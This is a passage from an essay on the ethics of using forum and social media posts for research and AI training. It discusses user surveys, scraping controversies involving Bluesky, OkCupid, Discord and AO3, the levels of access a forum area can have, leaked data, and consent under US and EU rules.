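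Very different reactions can also produce the same average. The average would rise by 6 points if everyone moved the slider by 6, but also if one person in five moved it by 30 and nobody else moved it. In the second case, consent would be very important to a minority. The slider also doesn't measure how wronged someone would feel on learning that a study had used her posts, so the small average effect is weak evidence that researchers can do without consent.

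### Opinion on AI training

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and neither included a question about training a language model that a company might later sell.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether AI companies should be able to train models on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent", giving social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples. Among 212 members of the public, 90 per cent were against and 4 per cent in favour. Among 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI), 64 per cent were against and 31 per cent in favour. The public's average answer was 1.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, so at least six in ten must have chosen 1, the strongest objection.

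The gap between the groups matters because practitioners decide what goes into training sets. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find tracing and contacting rights-holders burdensome, and may have a conflict of interest because faster development can help their careers. Even so, most practitioners agreed with the public.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall direction of the results. The team collected responses in 2025 through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in one another's questionnaires. Most respondents lived in Europe. The public sample was also more pessimistic about AI than the more than 5,000 Americans in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey. In the public sample, 10 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on society to be good, compared with 17 per cent in Pew's survey, though differences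 between countries may explain some of the gap.

The question also combined several issues. Respondents might have objected because they wanted payment for their videos, wanted to keep their posts away from strangers, or disliked AI companies. Loakman and Lin discuss the answers largely in terms of copyright, which the question did not mention. The question also did not cover academics who train a classifier for a health service. The difference between the 65 per cent of 2016 and the 90 per cent of 2025 therefore does not show that opposition to research has grown by 25 points.

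### What happens when researchers announce themselves

Objecting to an imaginary study has no consequences for respondents, so it helps to see how people react to a real researcher. In March 2003, Hudson and Bruckman (2004, *Go Away*) entered chatrooms on ICQ, a messaging service, under the name "Chat Study". In some rooms they said nothing. In others they announced that they were recording the conversation for a study of language, and in some of these they also invited people to opt in or opt out. They analysed 137 rooms where people were talking and a moderator was present.

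Moderators ejected researchers from 63.3 per cent of the rooms where they posted a message, compared with 29 per cent of those where they stayed silent. The ejection rate did not differ significantly between messages. Four of the 766 people who could opt in to the research did so, and two of the 443 who could opt out did.

Hudson and Bruckman concluded that people in chatrooms generally do not approve of being studied without their consent. Their results partly support this. Ten of the researchers' 77 ejections came with an explicit objection to being studied, such as "we dont do studies", but 13 came with a complaint about spam or advertising, and many others with insults. The researchers did not post an equally long message about something else in any room, so they could not separate dislike of research from dislike of interruption, as they acknowledge. A single irritated moderator could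 also eject them on behalf of everyone in the room, and rooms with more moderators were more likely to eject them.

On a forum, researchers can post a notice in its own thread without interrupting a conversation, as they would in a live chatroom. For *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health*, Lobban, Caton and colleagues (2025) obtained posts from several British mental health forums in different ways. One forum let people agree to research when they signed up, without making it a condition of joining, and the posts of those who agreed made up 53 per cent of its data. Where the forum's hosts emailed users afterwards to ask them to opt in, about 4.8 per cent consented. On open forums, the team announced the study and offered to remove anyone's posts on request. Nobody asked for this, and one user wrote that the detailed explanation was reassuring.

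These figures come from different forums, so they are not a controlled comparison, but support for research is unlikely to have ranged from one user in twenty to all of them. Most people did not respond to an email or a posted notice, so the amount of usable data depended on whether researchers treated silence as refusal or consent. In Hudson and Bruckman's experiment, 2 of 443 people opted out when given that option, and 4 of 766 opted in when given that one. Many of the others may not have read the message, so their silence doesn't show whether they objected.

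### The Bluesky dataset

A much louder reaction followed on Bluesky, a social network whose posts all pass through a public feed that anyone can copy. On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien uploaded a dataset of one million Bluesky posts to Hugging Face, the machine-learning platform where he worked. Its stated purpose was machine-learning research and experimentation with social media data, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). The dataset included the full text of each post, when it appeared and who wrote it.

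Hundreds of people replied angrily that van Strien had taken their posts without permission. Within hours he deleted the dataset and apologised, writing that he had violated "principles of transparency and consent in data collection". In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan describes profanity and accusations of theft in some of the replies, and says the episode left the AI community feeling unwelcome on Bluesky.

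The protest persuaded one person to withdraw a dataset, but it also led others to release larger ones. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* found datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts on Hugging Face, and at least six others. Some of their creators were deliberately provoking Bluesky users. The description of the largest dataset included an imaginary dialogue that mocked the people whose posts were collected and advised anyone who did not want to be recorded not to post.

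It is unclear how many Bluesky users shared the anger. Outraged people are more likely to reply than those who don't mind, and a few hundred replies are a tiny fraction of a network with millions of users. The episode does show that some people feel strongly about copying, even on a platform that makes it technically easy and does little to hide that.

Van Strien had included each post's author in the dataset, which may have made matters worse. 404 Media contrasts his dataset with a research paper from earlier in 2024 that used 235 million Bluesky posts. The researchers had anonymised the data and explained how users could ask to be left out.

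### Why people delete their posts

Deletion seems like the clearest signal a forum user can send, because it is deliberate. In *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, Reagle (2023) investigated how common it is and what people mean by it. In August 2022 he checked submissions made since 1 March. Users had deleted 48 per cent of their submissions on three popular advice subreddits (r/Advice, r/AmItheAsshole and r/relationship_advice), 32 per cent in a group of fourteen subreddits on sensitive subjects, including r/Anxiety and r/SuicideWatch, and about 20 per cent on subreddits about technology.

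He tracked recent posts on the advice subreddits and found that most deletions happened within the first day or week. An archive that copies posts as they appear will therefore contain many that their authors soon deleted.

Reagle also interviewed 30 people who had posted on the advice subreddits, most of whom had recently deleted a post. Ten mentioned fear of exposure, often because anyone who clicked on their username could find the post in their history. Nine had deleted because they had their answer or the problem had passed. Four had changed their minds or been venting a passing emotion, and another four felt attacked or misunderstood. One interviewee made up posts for r/relationships and r/legaladvice when bored at work, and deleted them so that the contradictory life stories would not reveal that they were invented. Training data collected from advice posts may therefore include some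 fiction.

Most interviewees (16) were not worried that archives might keep copies of their posts, while four were mildly concerned and three moderately. None expressed strong concern, which Reagle defined as condemning the archives or saying they would change their behaviour. Eleven had not known about the particular archives and services, while six had. Interviewees mainly wanted to stop others from connecting a post with their identity or their other activity on Reddit.

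By contrast, 64 per cent of respondents to the Twitter survey were uncomfortable with researchers using a tweet they had deleted. Pseudonyms may explain part of the difference, since people who tweet under their own names have more to fear from a surviving copy. Reagle also asked about archives in general, whereas the survey asked about a researcher using the respondent's own words.

The people he failed to reach may matter more. About 7 per cent of the Reddit users he contacted responded, but fewer than 2 per cent of those with throwaway accounts did. The interviews therefore provide the least information about the people who tried hardest to leave no trace, including the woman who posted in r/Anxiety.

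### Who is missing from the evidence

All the surveys and interviews leave out people who refuse to take part in research. The Twitter respondents worked on a site where academic studies are a regular source of small jobs, and Gilbert and colleagues recruited through commercial survey panels that paid each person $2.75. The people most hostile to being studied probably stayed away from both. The surveys therefore probably understate strong objections, though they may also miss people who care too little to fill in a questionnaire.

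Nationality also limits the results. About 93 per cent of the Twitter users lived in the United States, and all the Reddit users were American. Most important for forum data, neither survey focused on people who had written about an illness or a crisis. Someone who mostly posts memes may struggle to imagine how she would feel if a dataset contained her account of a panic attack.

Hypothetical questions can distort answers in either direction. Respondents may object more in a survey than they would in practice, because they rarely notice when someone uses their posts. They may also object less, because a hypothetical study doesn't quote anything they regret posting. On Bluesky and in the chatrooms, people were reacting to actual recording, but those events captured the most vocal reactions. A better test would be to tell a random sample of forum users that a particular dataset contains their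 posts, show them those posts, and offer to delete them.

### Whether discomfort makes research wrong

Even a perfect survey finding that 65 per cent of forum members disliked a planned dataset would not settle what they are entitled to. Members of an extremist forum would probably object almost unanimously to research on how they recruit, but that would be a poor reason to stop it. Hudson and Bruckman similarly argue that even if recording a chatroom greatly displeases people, that does not by itself rule out the research. Their own experiment involved 2,260 people who had not consented to it.

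If 70 per cent of r/Anxiety's members approved of a dataset, they could not give permission for the other 30 per cent, just as most patients on a ward cannot agree to a trial for everyone. Surveys can help a researcher predict how many people would refuse, but those people's objections would still count.

Some objections also rest on mistakes about how public a forum is. Hudson and Bruckman (2005) argue that people expected privacy in the chatrooms they studied, even though these were public. Such objections still matter because, as the HHS committee recognised, someone may have posted only because of the mistake. Researchers are also much better placed than users to correct it.

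Philosophers disagree about whether a study can harm someone who never learns of it. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, may say that a person who never finds out has lost nothing. Hudson and Bruckman point out that this assumes she never will find out, which is doubtful. It is even more doubtful when the dataset is public. Others hold that people have a right to decide whether to take part, and that ignoring this right wrongs them even if they remain unaware. Surveys cannot settle this disagreement, because asking people how they would feel about a study means telling them about it.

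Users' discomfort matters on either view because it can damage the forum as well as upset individuals. Lobban and colleagues warn that people who feel their data is being misused may no longer feel safe and may leave, which on a mental health forum could mean losing a source of help. That would give researchers reason to be careful even with objections that seem misguided. However, the surveys measured opinions and did not track whether learning about research made people post less.

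## Open, members-only and private areas: what to collect from each

Three-quarters of the respondents in the Twitter survey were uncomfortable with a study using tweets from a protected account, so people do care about limits on who can read their tweets. Forum restrictions are harder to interpret, because the person posting usually didn't set them, and whoever did may not have been thinking about privacy. It helps to ask whom a restriction keeps out. A login page that admits anyone with an email address stops some programs and people who won't take the time to register. A moderator might instead turn away a particular kind of reader, such as journalists, and members may write more freely as a result.

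The defaults in this table are starting points, and each has exceptions.

| Who can read the area | Default | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, without an account | Collect | The forum forbids research, or the author has since closed or deleted the post |
| Anyone who registers | Ask the forum's operators first | If the subject is sensitive, ask the members too |
| People a moderator approves | Ask the moderators and the members first | If moderators approve everyone, treat it as open registration |
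| People with an invitation | Leave out | The members knowingly invite the researcher, or the invitation is posted publicly |
| The people in a direct conversation | Leave out | Everyone in the conversation agrees |
| Outsiders, but only because of a leak | Leave out | The data is evidence of serious wrongdoing that no other source could supply |

### What each restriction shows about the audience

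Anyone can read a post on an open forum page, but its author may not have wanted strangers to. Sugiura (2016), in *Researching Online Forums*, compares open posts both to letters to a newspaper and to a conversation on a bus, though only the letters are meant for the public. The University of Canterbury's *Social Media and Research* suggests checking whether a blog advertises or cross-posts to attract readers. Even without such signs, collecting open posts is a reasonable default, because neither the author nor the forum has tried to keep readers out.

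Researchers disagree most about whether forums with **open registration** are public. Sugiura classes forums that require registration and a password as private. That rule is easy to apply, but it treats a graphics-card forum with a login page like a closed group for survivors of abuse. Other researchers count some members-only areas as public. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026) studied a Discord server (a separate community on the chat platform) and described channels as publicly accessible if any member of the server could see them.

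*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) similarly counted servers for the online game Roblox as public because any registered user could enter. Its data came from 105,214 users, including children, who are less likely than adults to have thought about who might be recording them. The study avoided restricted servers and argued that asking so many users for consent afterwards was impractical and might identify them. That is a fair reason for not asking the users, but a weaker one for not asking the servers' owners, who were far fewer.

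Although registration reveals little about privacy, there are still reasons to ask a forum's operators before collecting members-only posts. One reason is that a researcher who registers looks like any other member. Perez Vallejos, Koene and colleagues (2017), in *Accessing Online Data for Youth Mental Health Research*, warn that joining a support forum to collect its posts raises the ethical problems of covert observation. Distress may also make members less alert to the possibility of being watched. The operators can explain why the login exists and what they have promised members, although, as Sugiura notes, moderators cannot speak for the users.

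**Approval by a moderator** is better evidence of a limited audience if the moderator sometimes refuses applicants. When a group asks applicants about their diagnosis and rejects those without one, members have reason to expect that their readers share it. They have little reason to expect this if a program approves every application within seconds. Before applying to join, researchers can ask the moderators how they decide.

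An invitation normally means that somebody chose the readers, but people can pass invitations on. Discord's *Privacy Policy* warns users that some server owners publish their invitation links on public websites, and that "anyone can access these servers". A link published this way is close to open registration. If a member passes on a link meant for friends, a researcher can get in just as easily, but the other members have not chosen to widen their audience.

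People who send direct messages have usually chosen who will read them. Perez Vallejos and colleagues say that users of Kooth, a British counselling service for young people, can expect more privacy when writing to a counsellor than when posting on its peer-support forum. If one person agrees to share a conversation, that consent doesn't cover what the other person wrote.

### When the level of access is misleading

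Some sites require a login for reasons that have little to do with privacy. Reddit's reasons include advertising and blocking scraping bots, neither of which makes a post in r/Anxiety more confidential. The login still matters to a researcher who plans to collect posts with a program, because one of its purposes is to keep such programs out, even if any person may read the posts.

A members-only group with a million members may be effectively public, because nobody in it can know who is reading, and a member who posts a secret there takes an obvious risk. But a large group can still exclude the readers its members fear most, so size alone does not determine whether it is private. A trade union, for example, might admit hundreds of thousands of workers to a forum and refuse their employers. Even though the workers had shared their posts with all the other members, they would have good reason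 to object if a researcher released those posts where employers could read them.

Access to a forum area can also change after people have posted there. If a private group of twenty friends later opens to everyone, anyone can read a post that its author wrote for those twenty people, and the author may have left long before the change. The safest rule is to treat a post according to its audience when it was written or its audience now, whichever is narrower.

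That rule can be too strict for a post that was open at first and closed later. If the author closed it, she has probably changed her mind about who should read it, and a researcher should respect that. If the platform closed it, a researcher would need to ask the platform about access, but could still treat the post as something the author wrote in the open.

Perez Vallejos and colleagues wanted to study posts that Kooth's moderators had intercepted before other users could see them, including some in which young people had accidentally revealed personal details such as a date of birth. The young people had written these posts for the whole peer forum, but only a moderator saw them, so researchers should treat them as private and obtain them only with the service's cooperation. Perez Vallejos and colleagues recommend that the service itself include a way for users to opt in or out.

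### OkCupid

In May 2016 Emil Kirkegaard, a master's student at Aarhus University in Denmark, and Julius Bjerrekær released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. A program had collected the data between November 2014 and March 2015. It included usernames, ages, locations and answers to thousands of questions, some of them about sex and health. When someone asked whether the team had anonymised the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public" (Zimmer, 2016, *Wired Editorial*).

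Only part of the data was public. Anyone could find many users' photographs, ages, sexual orientation and profile text through Google, according to Fortune (2016). But answers to about 2,600 of the most popular questions were visible only to people who had logged in and answered the same questions.

Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær (2016) argued in *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset* that these answers were public too. An account was free, and the site's terms warned that anything users submitted "might potentially be publicly accessible". Users could also mark any answer as private, and the program collected only answers they left visible. The two compared their work to taking pictures in an ordinary pub.

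The option to answer privately is the best of these arguments, because it gave people a choice about each answer. But a private answer was hidden from everyone else, so users had no way to show an answer to possible partners while keeping it out of a public file. The site also required people to answer a question about sex themselves before they could see how somebody else had answered it. An account set up for scraping can meet that condition with made-up answers.

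Gorcenski, in *When Open Science Isn't*, objected that the files put complete usernames beside answers on sexual preferences and health habits. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær explained that they had kept the usernames partly because they had forgotten to collect the profile text, and researchers could use the names to fetch it later. They had left photographs out of the release, and acknowledged that facial-recognition software might be able to link the photographs to people's Facebook pages. Publishing the usernames undid much of the protection from leaving out the photographs, because the usernames would lead to them.

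Mic's *70,000 OkCupid Users' Data Has Been Published* partly defended the release, calling the dataset "a convenient collection of information that was already available by inconvenient means". But some answers were behind a login, which helped limit their audience to other people using a dating site. Under the defaults above, the team could have analysed the open profiles as long as it didn't publish usernames, but it should have asked OkCupid before collecting the answers behind the login, and asked users before releasing such intimate information.

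The Open Science Framework, the repository hosting the data, removed it after OkCupid made a copyright claim (Retraction Watch, *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim*, 2016). The Danish data protection agency sent Kirkegaard questions and dropped the case in July 2017. After the removal, another account posted a copy with 68,371 records on the repository Figshare (Spyder IDE, *OKCupid Datasets*, 2021).

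### Discord Unveiled

The largest collection of Discord messages came from servers that had advertised for members. In *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled a tenth of the 31,673 servers they found on 17 November 2024 in Discovery, a directory where Discord users can look for servers and read public messages before joining. They used Discord's API to collect 2.05 billion messages by 4.7 million users from those servers' publicly accessible channels, and released the messages with usernames replaced by pseudonyms.

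Aquino and colleagues argued that the data came only from groups "explicitly considered public" under terms that every user accepts. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, a Discord spokesperson also described the servers as "discoverable and widely accessible", but said that scraping them without written consent broke the company's rules.

In *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online*, 404 Media objected on behalf of users, many of whom are children and teenagers. It thought it implausible that a 15-year-old looking for a Fortnite server expected his jokes to end up in a public database five years later. Discord's chatrooms also feel less public than Reddit because nobody can search all of them at once. Aquino and colleagues themselves describe Discord as "semi-private" when explaining why it is worth studying.

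The servers in Discovery each had at least 1,000 members and had sought more, so it is hard to argue that recent messages there had a restricted audience. Older messages may have had a much smaller one. The team established that the servers were public in November 2024, then collected messages from as far back as 2015. Anyone who joins a Discord server can read all surviving messages in its public channels, including those written when its only members were a few friends. The dataset records when each server was created but not when it became public, so researchers using it can't separate messages written for thousands of strangers from those written for a few people.

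The team could have reduced this problem by collecting only messages posted after a server appeared in the directory or, if Discord would not supply that date, only those from the last few months. Either limit would have excluded much of the ten-year record that made the dataset valuable to researchers. Zenodo, the repository hosting the files, later suspended downloads at the request of the programme chairs of ICWSM, an academic conference on social media.

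### Archive of Our Own

On Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit fan fiction site, authors choose for each story whether anyone can read it or only registered users. The restriction is therefore much better evidence of an author's wishes than a login that covers a whole site. In April 2025 a Hugging Face user called nyuuzyou released the full text of about 12.6 million AO3 stories, with their authors' usernames. nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* described the stories as publicly available, and *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an article on the fan-written wiki Fanlore, likewise says the scrape took only unlocked stories.

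The collector therefore stayed within the open area, but authors were still furious. They complained that nobody had asked them before taking their work for AI training. One wrote that the dataset's defenders saw writing as an end product to collect or profit from, and ignored the choices and labour behind it. Defenders called the dataset "pro-information". One argued that it was fair use and that AO3's operator, which does not own the stories, had no right to demand their removal. Another thought the authors were attacking a small, open project for the conduct of large AI companies that conceal what they train on.

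It is unclear whether authors who leave a story unlocked on AO3 have agreed to its collection, though they had some warning. In an earlier statement, *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, AO3's operator, the Organization for Transformative Works, advised authors worried about scraping to restrict their stories to registered users, but admitted that this would not stop every scraper. It also said it had no policy against responsible data collection, such as academic research, but made no exceptions to its technical limits for researchers.

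After that advice, a lock could mean that an author wanted a smaller audience, or that she was happy for anyone to read her story but wanted to keep it out of training sets. Researchers should leave locked stories out in either case, even though anyone with an account can read them. Leaving a story unlocked is much weaker evidence of consent than locking it is of refusal. The author may never have seen the advice or may have stopped visiting years ago, and locking the story would have shut out every reader without an account.

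By 23 April, the datasets on Hugging Face had been deleted or disabled because of takedown notices. According to Fanlore, nyuuzyou filed a counterclaim and uploaded copies to ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and to a personal website based in Russia. The ModelScope copy disappeared within hours, but the one on the personal website stayed up. Many authors responded by locking their stories, so readers without accounts lost access to them.

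The open setting is a good argument for letting researchers read and analyse the stories, but it doesn't by itself justify republishing 12.6 million complete works under their authors' usernames. Johnson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have planned a smaller fan-fiction test set that would replace titles and pseudonyms with numbers and require anyone who wants access to confirm that they will not train models on the stories.

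### Closed groups that would refuse

Asking for consent works badly when a group has something to hide. Members of an extremist forum would refuse a researcher, and might threaten one who gave a real name, but their objections are a poor reason to stop the research. Supporters of covert study also argue that moderation tools trained only on open posts may miss the language people use among themselves.

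Research on cybercrime gives this last argument some support. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, used 1.28 million messages from 55 Discord servers, found with search terms such as "malicious hacking" and "scam". They describe such communities as semi-closed. They picked 100 messages that looked hard to understand and asked three graduate students what each one meant. A language model took "cheese pizza" in one message literally, but it was code for images of child sexual abuse.

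When the students saw each message alone, their readings matched an interpretation reviewed by a security expert for an average of 2.7 messages. The average rose to 5.3 when they also saw the twenty messages on either side, and to 62.7 when they had the channel's full history, web searches and help from a language model. Because they received all this help together, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the longer history. Still, the experiment suggests that a team that collects only a few suspicious messages, to intrude as little as possible, may misunderstand them.

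The main argument against covert collection is that copying a closed extremist group's whole channel also captures posts by members who aren't committed extremists, such as curious teenagers or people trying to leave, and may capture the addresses of people the group is harassing. A researcher who gets in by inventing a life story also cannot claim to have permission, because the moderator agreed to admit someone with a false identity. Police officers who infiltrate groups usually answer to courts or senior officers, but a doctoral student collecting training data has no comparable supervision.

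The exception could also spread to other research. Perez Vallejos and colleagues criticise researchers who take sensitive data without permission because the benefits to society seem to outweigh the harm. A team studying suicide could use the same reasoning to collect posts from a private support group, and with more lives at stake than in many studies of extremism. The exception is easier to limit if it depends on what the group does, since members who use a closed forum to organise violence have a much weaker claim to be left alone than members who use one to cope.

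Groups that recruit also need places where strangers can find them, so researchers should first check what they can learn from open posts. If the question requires closed material, a defensible study would need an ethics board's approval and a plan for what to do if the researchers discover a crime or a threat. They would enter without inventing an identity, for example through a publicly posted link, and would not release the messages. As a useful precaution, Okatsu and colleagues used downloadable open-weight models so that they did not have to send sensitive messages to an outside AI company. A team that only wants more conversational text has no justification for entering such a group.

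### Leaked data

A leak can put the contents of a private area on the open web. Researchers can argue that using the leaked files does little further harm, since anyone can already download them. Leaks can also reveal what people would never show a researcher. If a hacker published the messages of an extremist forum's leaders, historians and security researchers could learn how the leaders chose their targets without deceiving anybody.

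The argument for using leaked posts resembles the "already public" argument, which assumes that the author chose to post in an open area. Members of a private support group made no such choice when someone broke into the server. Further use of a leak can also harm them. A team that cleans the data, sorts it by author and releases it as a dataset makes the victims easier to find, and researchers who reward leaks with attention may encourage more of them. Researchers also have little means of checking whether the thief altered the files.

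In 2024, 404 Media reported that a service called Spy.pet had placed bots in Discord servers, including some that were not public, and archived the messages without anonymising them. Discord banned accounts associated with the service days after the first report. Once converted into a tidy file, such messages may look just like those in Discord Unveiled. A researcher who downloads an archive therefore needs to find out how its maker got access to the messages, and should not use it if nobody can say.

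The exception for serious wrongdoing is narrow. It might cover a historian who examines only the messages of a violent group's leaders, where no other record exists. It would not cover training a general-purpose language model, because developers can train on other conversations and don't need those particular people's secrets.

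## When consent is needed and how it can be obtained

Informed consent, a demanding standard in research ethics, means that people agree voluntarily after learning what the research will do. US and European rules often allow studies of open posts without it, which leaves researchers to decide whether to ask forum members before collecting their posts.

### What informed consent requires

HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) sets out the Common Rule's elements of consent. Researchers must give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part, in language they can understand. This includes the study's purpose, procedures and duration, its foreseeable risks and benefits, how far the researchers will keep records confidential, and whom to contact with questions. People must be free to refuse, or to withdraw later, without penalty.

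Researchers must also tell people whether anyone might remove the identifying details from their information and reuse it in other studies without asking them again. The woman who posted in r/Anxiety might let a university use her post to track distress during a pandemic, but refuse if she knew anyone could later download it. Lobban and colleagues make a similar point about changes of purpose. People who agree to research on improving a forum's design have not agreed to an algorithm that diagnoses them.

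Withdrawal of consent is hard to offer in machine learning. Researchers can delete a post from their own dataset, but that doesn't change a model they have already trained, and they can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. An honest consent request would give the date after which withdrawal will be only partial.

The Common Rule also allows broad consent, a looser form, for storing and reusing identifiable private information. Researchers must describe the types of study in general terms and say who might receive the data and how long it may be kept. They must also warn people that they won't be told about individual studies, including some they might have refused. If someone declines broad consent, an ethics board cannot later waive the need for that person's consent.

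### Whether accepting the terms of service counts

Reddit's 2024 user agreement explicitly permits AI training, but it is a weak basis for claiming that users have consented to a study. It doesn't describe any particular study or its risks. Users can't refuse the research and still join the site, and they can't withdraw later because the licence is irrevocable. They also grant that licence to Reddit, so it doesn't cover a researcher who scrapes their posts without Reddit's permission.

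Mentioning AI training brings the agreement closer to broad consent, but even broad consent requires a free choice and a way to withdraw. Lobban and colleagues consider consent invalid if people must give it to use a forum. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, criticise researchers who assume that users have consented to a study by accepting a platform's terms.

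Informed consent is meant to let people decide whether to take part in a study, which they can't do if they don't know the study exists. Someone could argue that adults are normally bound by contracts they haven't read, and that websites could hardly function otherwise. That may be a good reason to hold users to their obligations towards Reddit, but it doesn't mean they have given informed consent to research. The argument is weakest for mental health forums, whose members may have nowhere else to go for help.

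A forum could obtain valid consent at registration by adding a separate, optional box about research. Lobban and colleagues discussed this option with the hosts of one forum that made consent compulsory. The hosts refused because they feared fewer people would join. The study's public advisory group expected the opposite, that a real choice would build trust and increase sign-ups. Neither group had tested its prediction. The researchers left that forum's posts out of the study.

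Terms of service can still give a researcher a reason to stop. Sugiura notes that some forums use their terms to ask people not to do research there. Such a request shows that the host objects, though not necessarily that every member does.

### When US rules require consent

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that trains a model with its own money. Where the rule does apply, it requires consent only for human subjects research. Downloading posts from r/Anxiety usually doesn't count as human subjects research, but studying identifiable posts from a support group whose moderators vet every applicant could.

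Under one exemption for human subjects research, researchers may reuse existing identifiable information without consent if it is publicly available. They may also reuse private information if they record it in a form that doesn't readily reveal who the people are, don't contact them and don't try to re-identify them. A team studying a private group could therefore lose the exemption by writing to the members for permission.

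The HHS committee thought that data open only to approved researchers would often not count as publicly available. A study that uses an official platform programme could therefore face more ethics review than one that uses an old archive.

If a study is not exempt, the researchers can ask an ethics board to waive consent. The board must find that all five of these conditions hold:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
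2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If they want to use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the study without it.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, people will receive more information afterwards.

Suppose a team asks an ethics board to waive consent so that it can train a classifier on ten years of posts from a private depression group. A member could lose her job if her posts leaked, so the team would have to persuade the board that its security makes a leak very unlikely. If the team wants to keep usernames, it would also have to explain why it needs them. If the moderators have promised members that nothing will leave the group, the board could reasonably decide that a waiver would harm members' rights.

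A team could abuse the practicability condition by collecting from more people, since asking 18,000 people for consent is harder than asking 500. A board should ask whether a smaller sample, with real effort to reach each person, would answer the same question. According to the HHS committee, some boards also treat the difficulty of checking ages and identities online as evidence that consent is impracticable. The committee warned that this doesn't remove the separate legal requirement for parental permission when researchers may collect identifiable information about children under 13.

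Under the Common Rule, boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so even a careful board may leave out the most worrying part of a machine-learning project. A board reviewing the depression classifier would examine the risk of a leak, but might consider it outside its role to ask whether employers could later use the classifier on job applicants.

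### When European law requires consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that someone could reasonably link to a person, which can include a public post under a pseudonym. Anyone who processes such data needs a lawful basis from a fixed list. Consent is one, but an organisation can also rely on a task in the public interest or on its own legitimate interests.

Researchers may need consent for ethical reasons even when they have another lawful basis for processing posts. For example, a university may be allowed to process posts for a public-interest task without the posters' agreement, while its ethics board still requires researchers to ask for it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, discusses the consent that research ethics requires under its own heading in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal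 data for scientific research purposes* (2026).

Legitimate interest has three conditions. The organisation must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to do so, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. A company building a tool to detect depression could easily name an interest in better care, but it would have more trouble showing that it needs every post with its username, and that the benefits outweigh the posters' interest in keeping their illness out of the company's database.

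The EDPB gives scientific research several advantages. Researchers can often give their research significant weight in the balancing test, even if it is commercial. They don't have to show that the research is compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, although they still need a lawful basis. They can also refuse to erase a person's data if erasure would seriously impair the research and they have adopted suitable safeguards.

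These advantages apply only to genuine research, which the EDPB describes as work that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. A team that ignores its field's expectations about consent may therefore also weaken its legal position.

#### Health information that people have made public

The GDPR generally prohibits processing information about health, sexuality and certain other sensitive subjects. Researchers who want to use such information need an exception as well as a lawful basis. Explicit consent is one exception, and national or EU law may provide another. A third covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB accepts that this can include social media posts.

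The exception plausibly covers the woman's post about her panic attacks, since anyone could read it. It would be a poor fit if she had also described her husband's depression, because he would not have made that public himself. It is also a poor fit for a diagnosis that a classifier has inferred from her posts. It applies less clearly to a post in a members-only support group than to one in r/Anxiety.

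#### Companies that scrape for generative AI

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) address private companies that scrape websites, including discussion forums, to train systems that generate text or images. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the guidelines as making legitimate interest the most likely lawful basis and effectively ruling out consent. A company that scrapes millions of pages has no practical way to get consent from everyone who wrote them.

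Companies are more likely to pass the balancing test if they collect less data and protect people better. The EDPB suggests leaving out sensitive sources, collecting only freely accessible data and pseudonymising it. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, also points to opt-out tools and published lists of scraped sites.

A company may also not have to notify each person if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns companies not to rely on this exception routinely unless they are doing research, archiving or statistics. The EDPB is also cautious about sensitive data, such as health information. A company that takes steps to exclude this data may have a defence if its crawler collects a little by accident, but would struggle to use that defence after deliberately downloading r/SuicideWatch.

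The EDPB issued both sets of guidelines as drafts. It took comments on the research draft until 25 June 2026 (Hogan Lovells, 2026) and on the scraping draft until 30 October. The European Commission also proposed amendments to the GDPR in 2025, so the details are likely to change during a long project.

### What happens when researchers ask everyone

A researcher who may legally collect posts without consent still has to decide whether asking for it would be better. Much depends on how many people would answer. Suppose a team wants posts by 18,000 authors on a mental health forum and can reach 40 per cent of them. If 15 per cent of those reached answer, and 80 per cent of those who answer agree, the team will have consent from 864 authors, or 4.8 per cent of the total.

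| Stage | Authors remaining |
|---|---|
| Wrote posts | 18,000 |
| Can still be reached | 7,200 |
| Answer the request | 1,080 |
| Agree | 864 |

The team ends up with consent from 4.8 per cent of the authors, even though four out of five who answered said yes. Lobban and colleagues obtained consent from about the same share when forum hosts emailed their users, in smaller communities where people were easier to contact. They found this method impossible on large forums because too many users had left.

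The 864 are also unlikely to resemble the other authors. Suppose 3,000 of the 18,000 authors wrote during a severe crisis, often from throwaway accounts. If the team can reach only 20 per cent of them, 10 per cent of those answer and 60 per cent of those agree, 36 remain. People in crisis would then make up about 4 per cent of the authors in the dataset, compared with 17 per cent on the forum. A classifier trained on this dataset would have few examples from the group it is most important to recognise.

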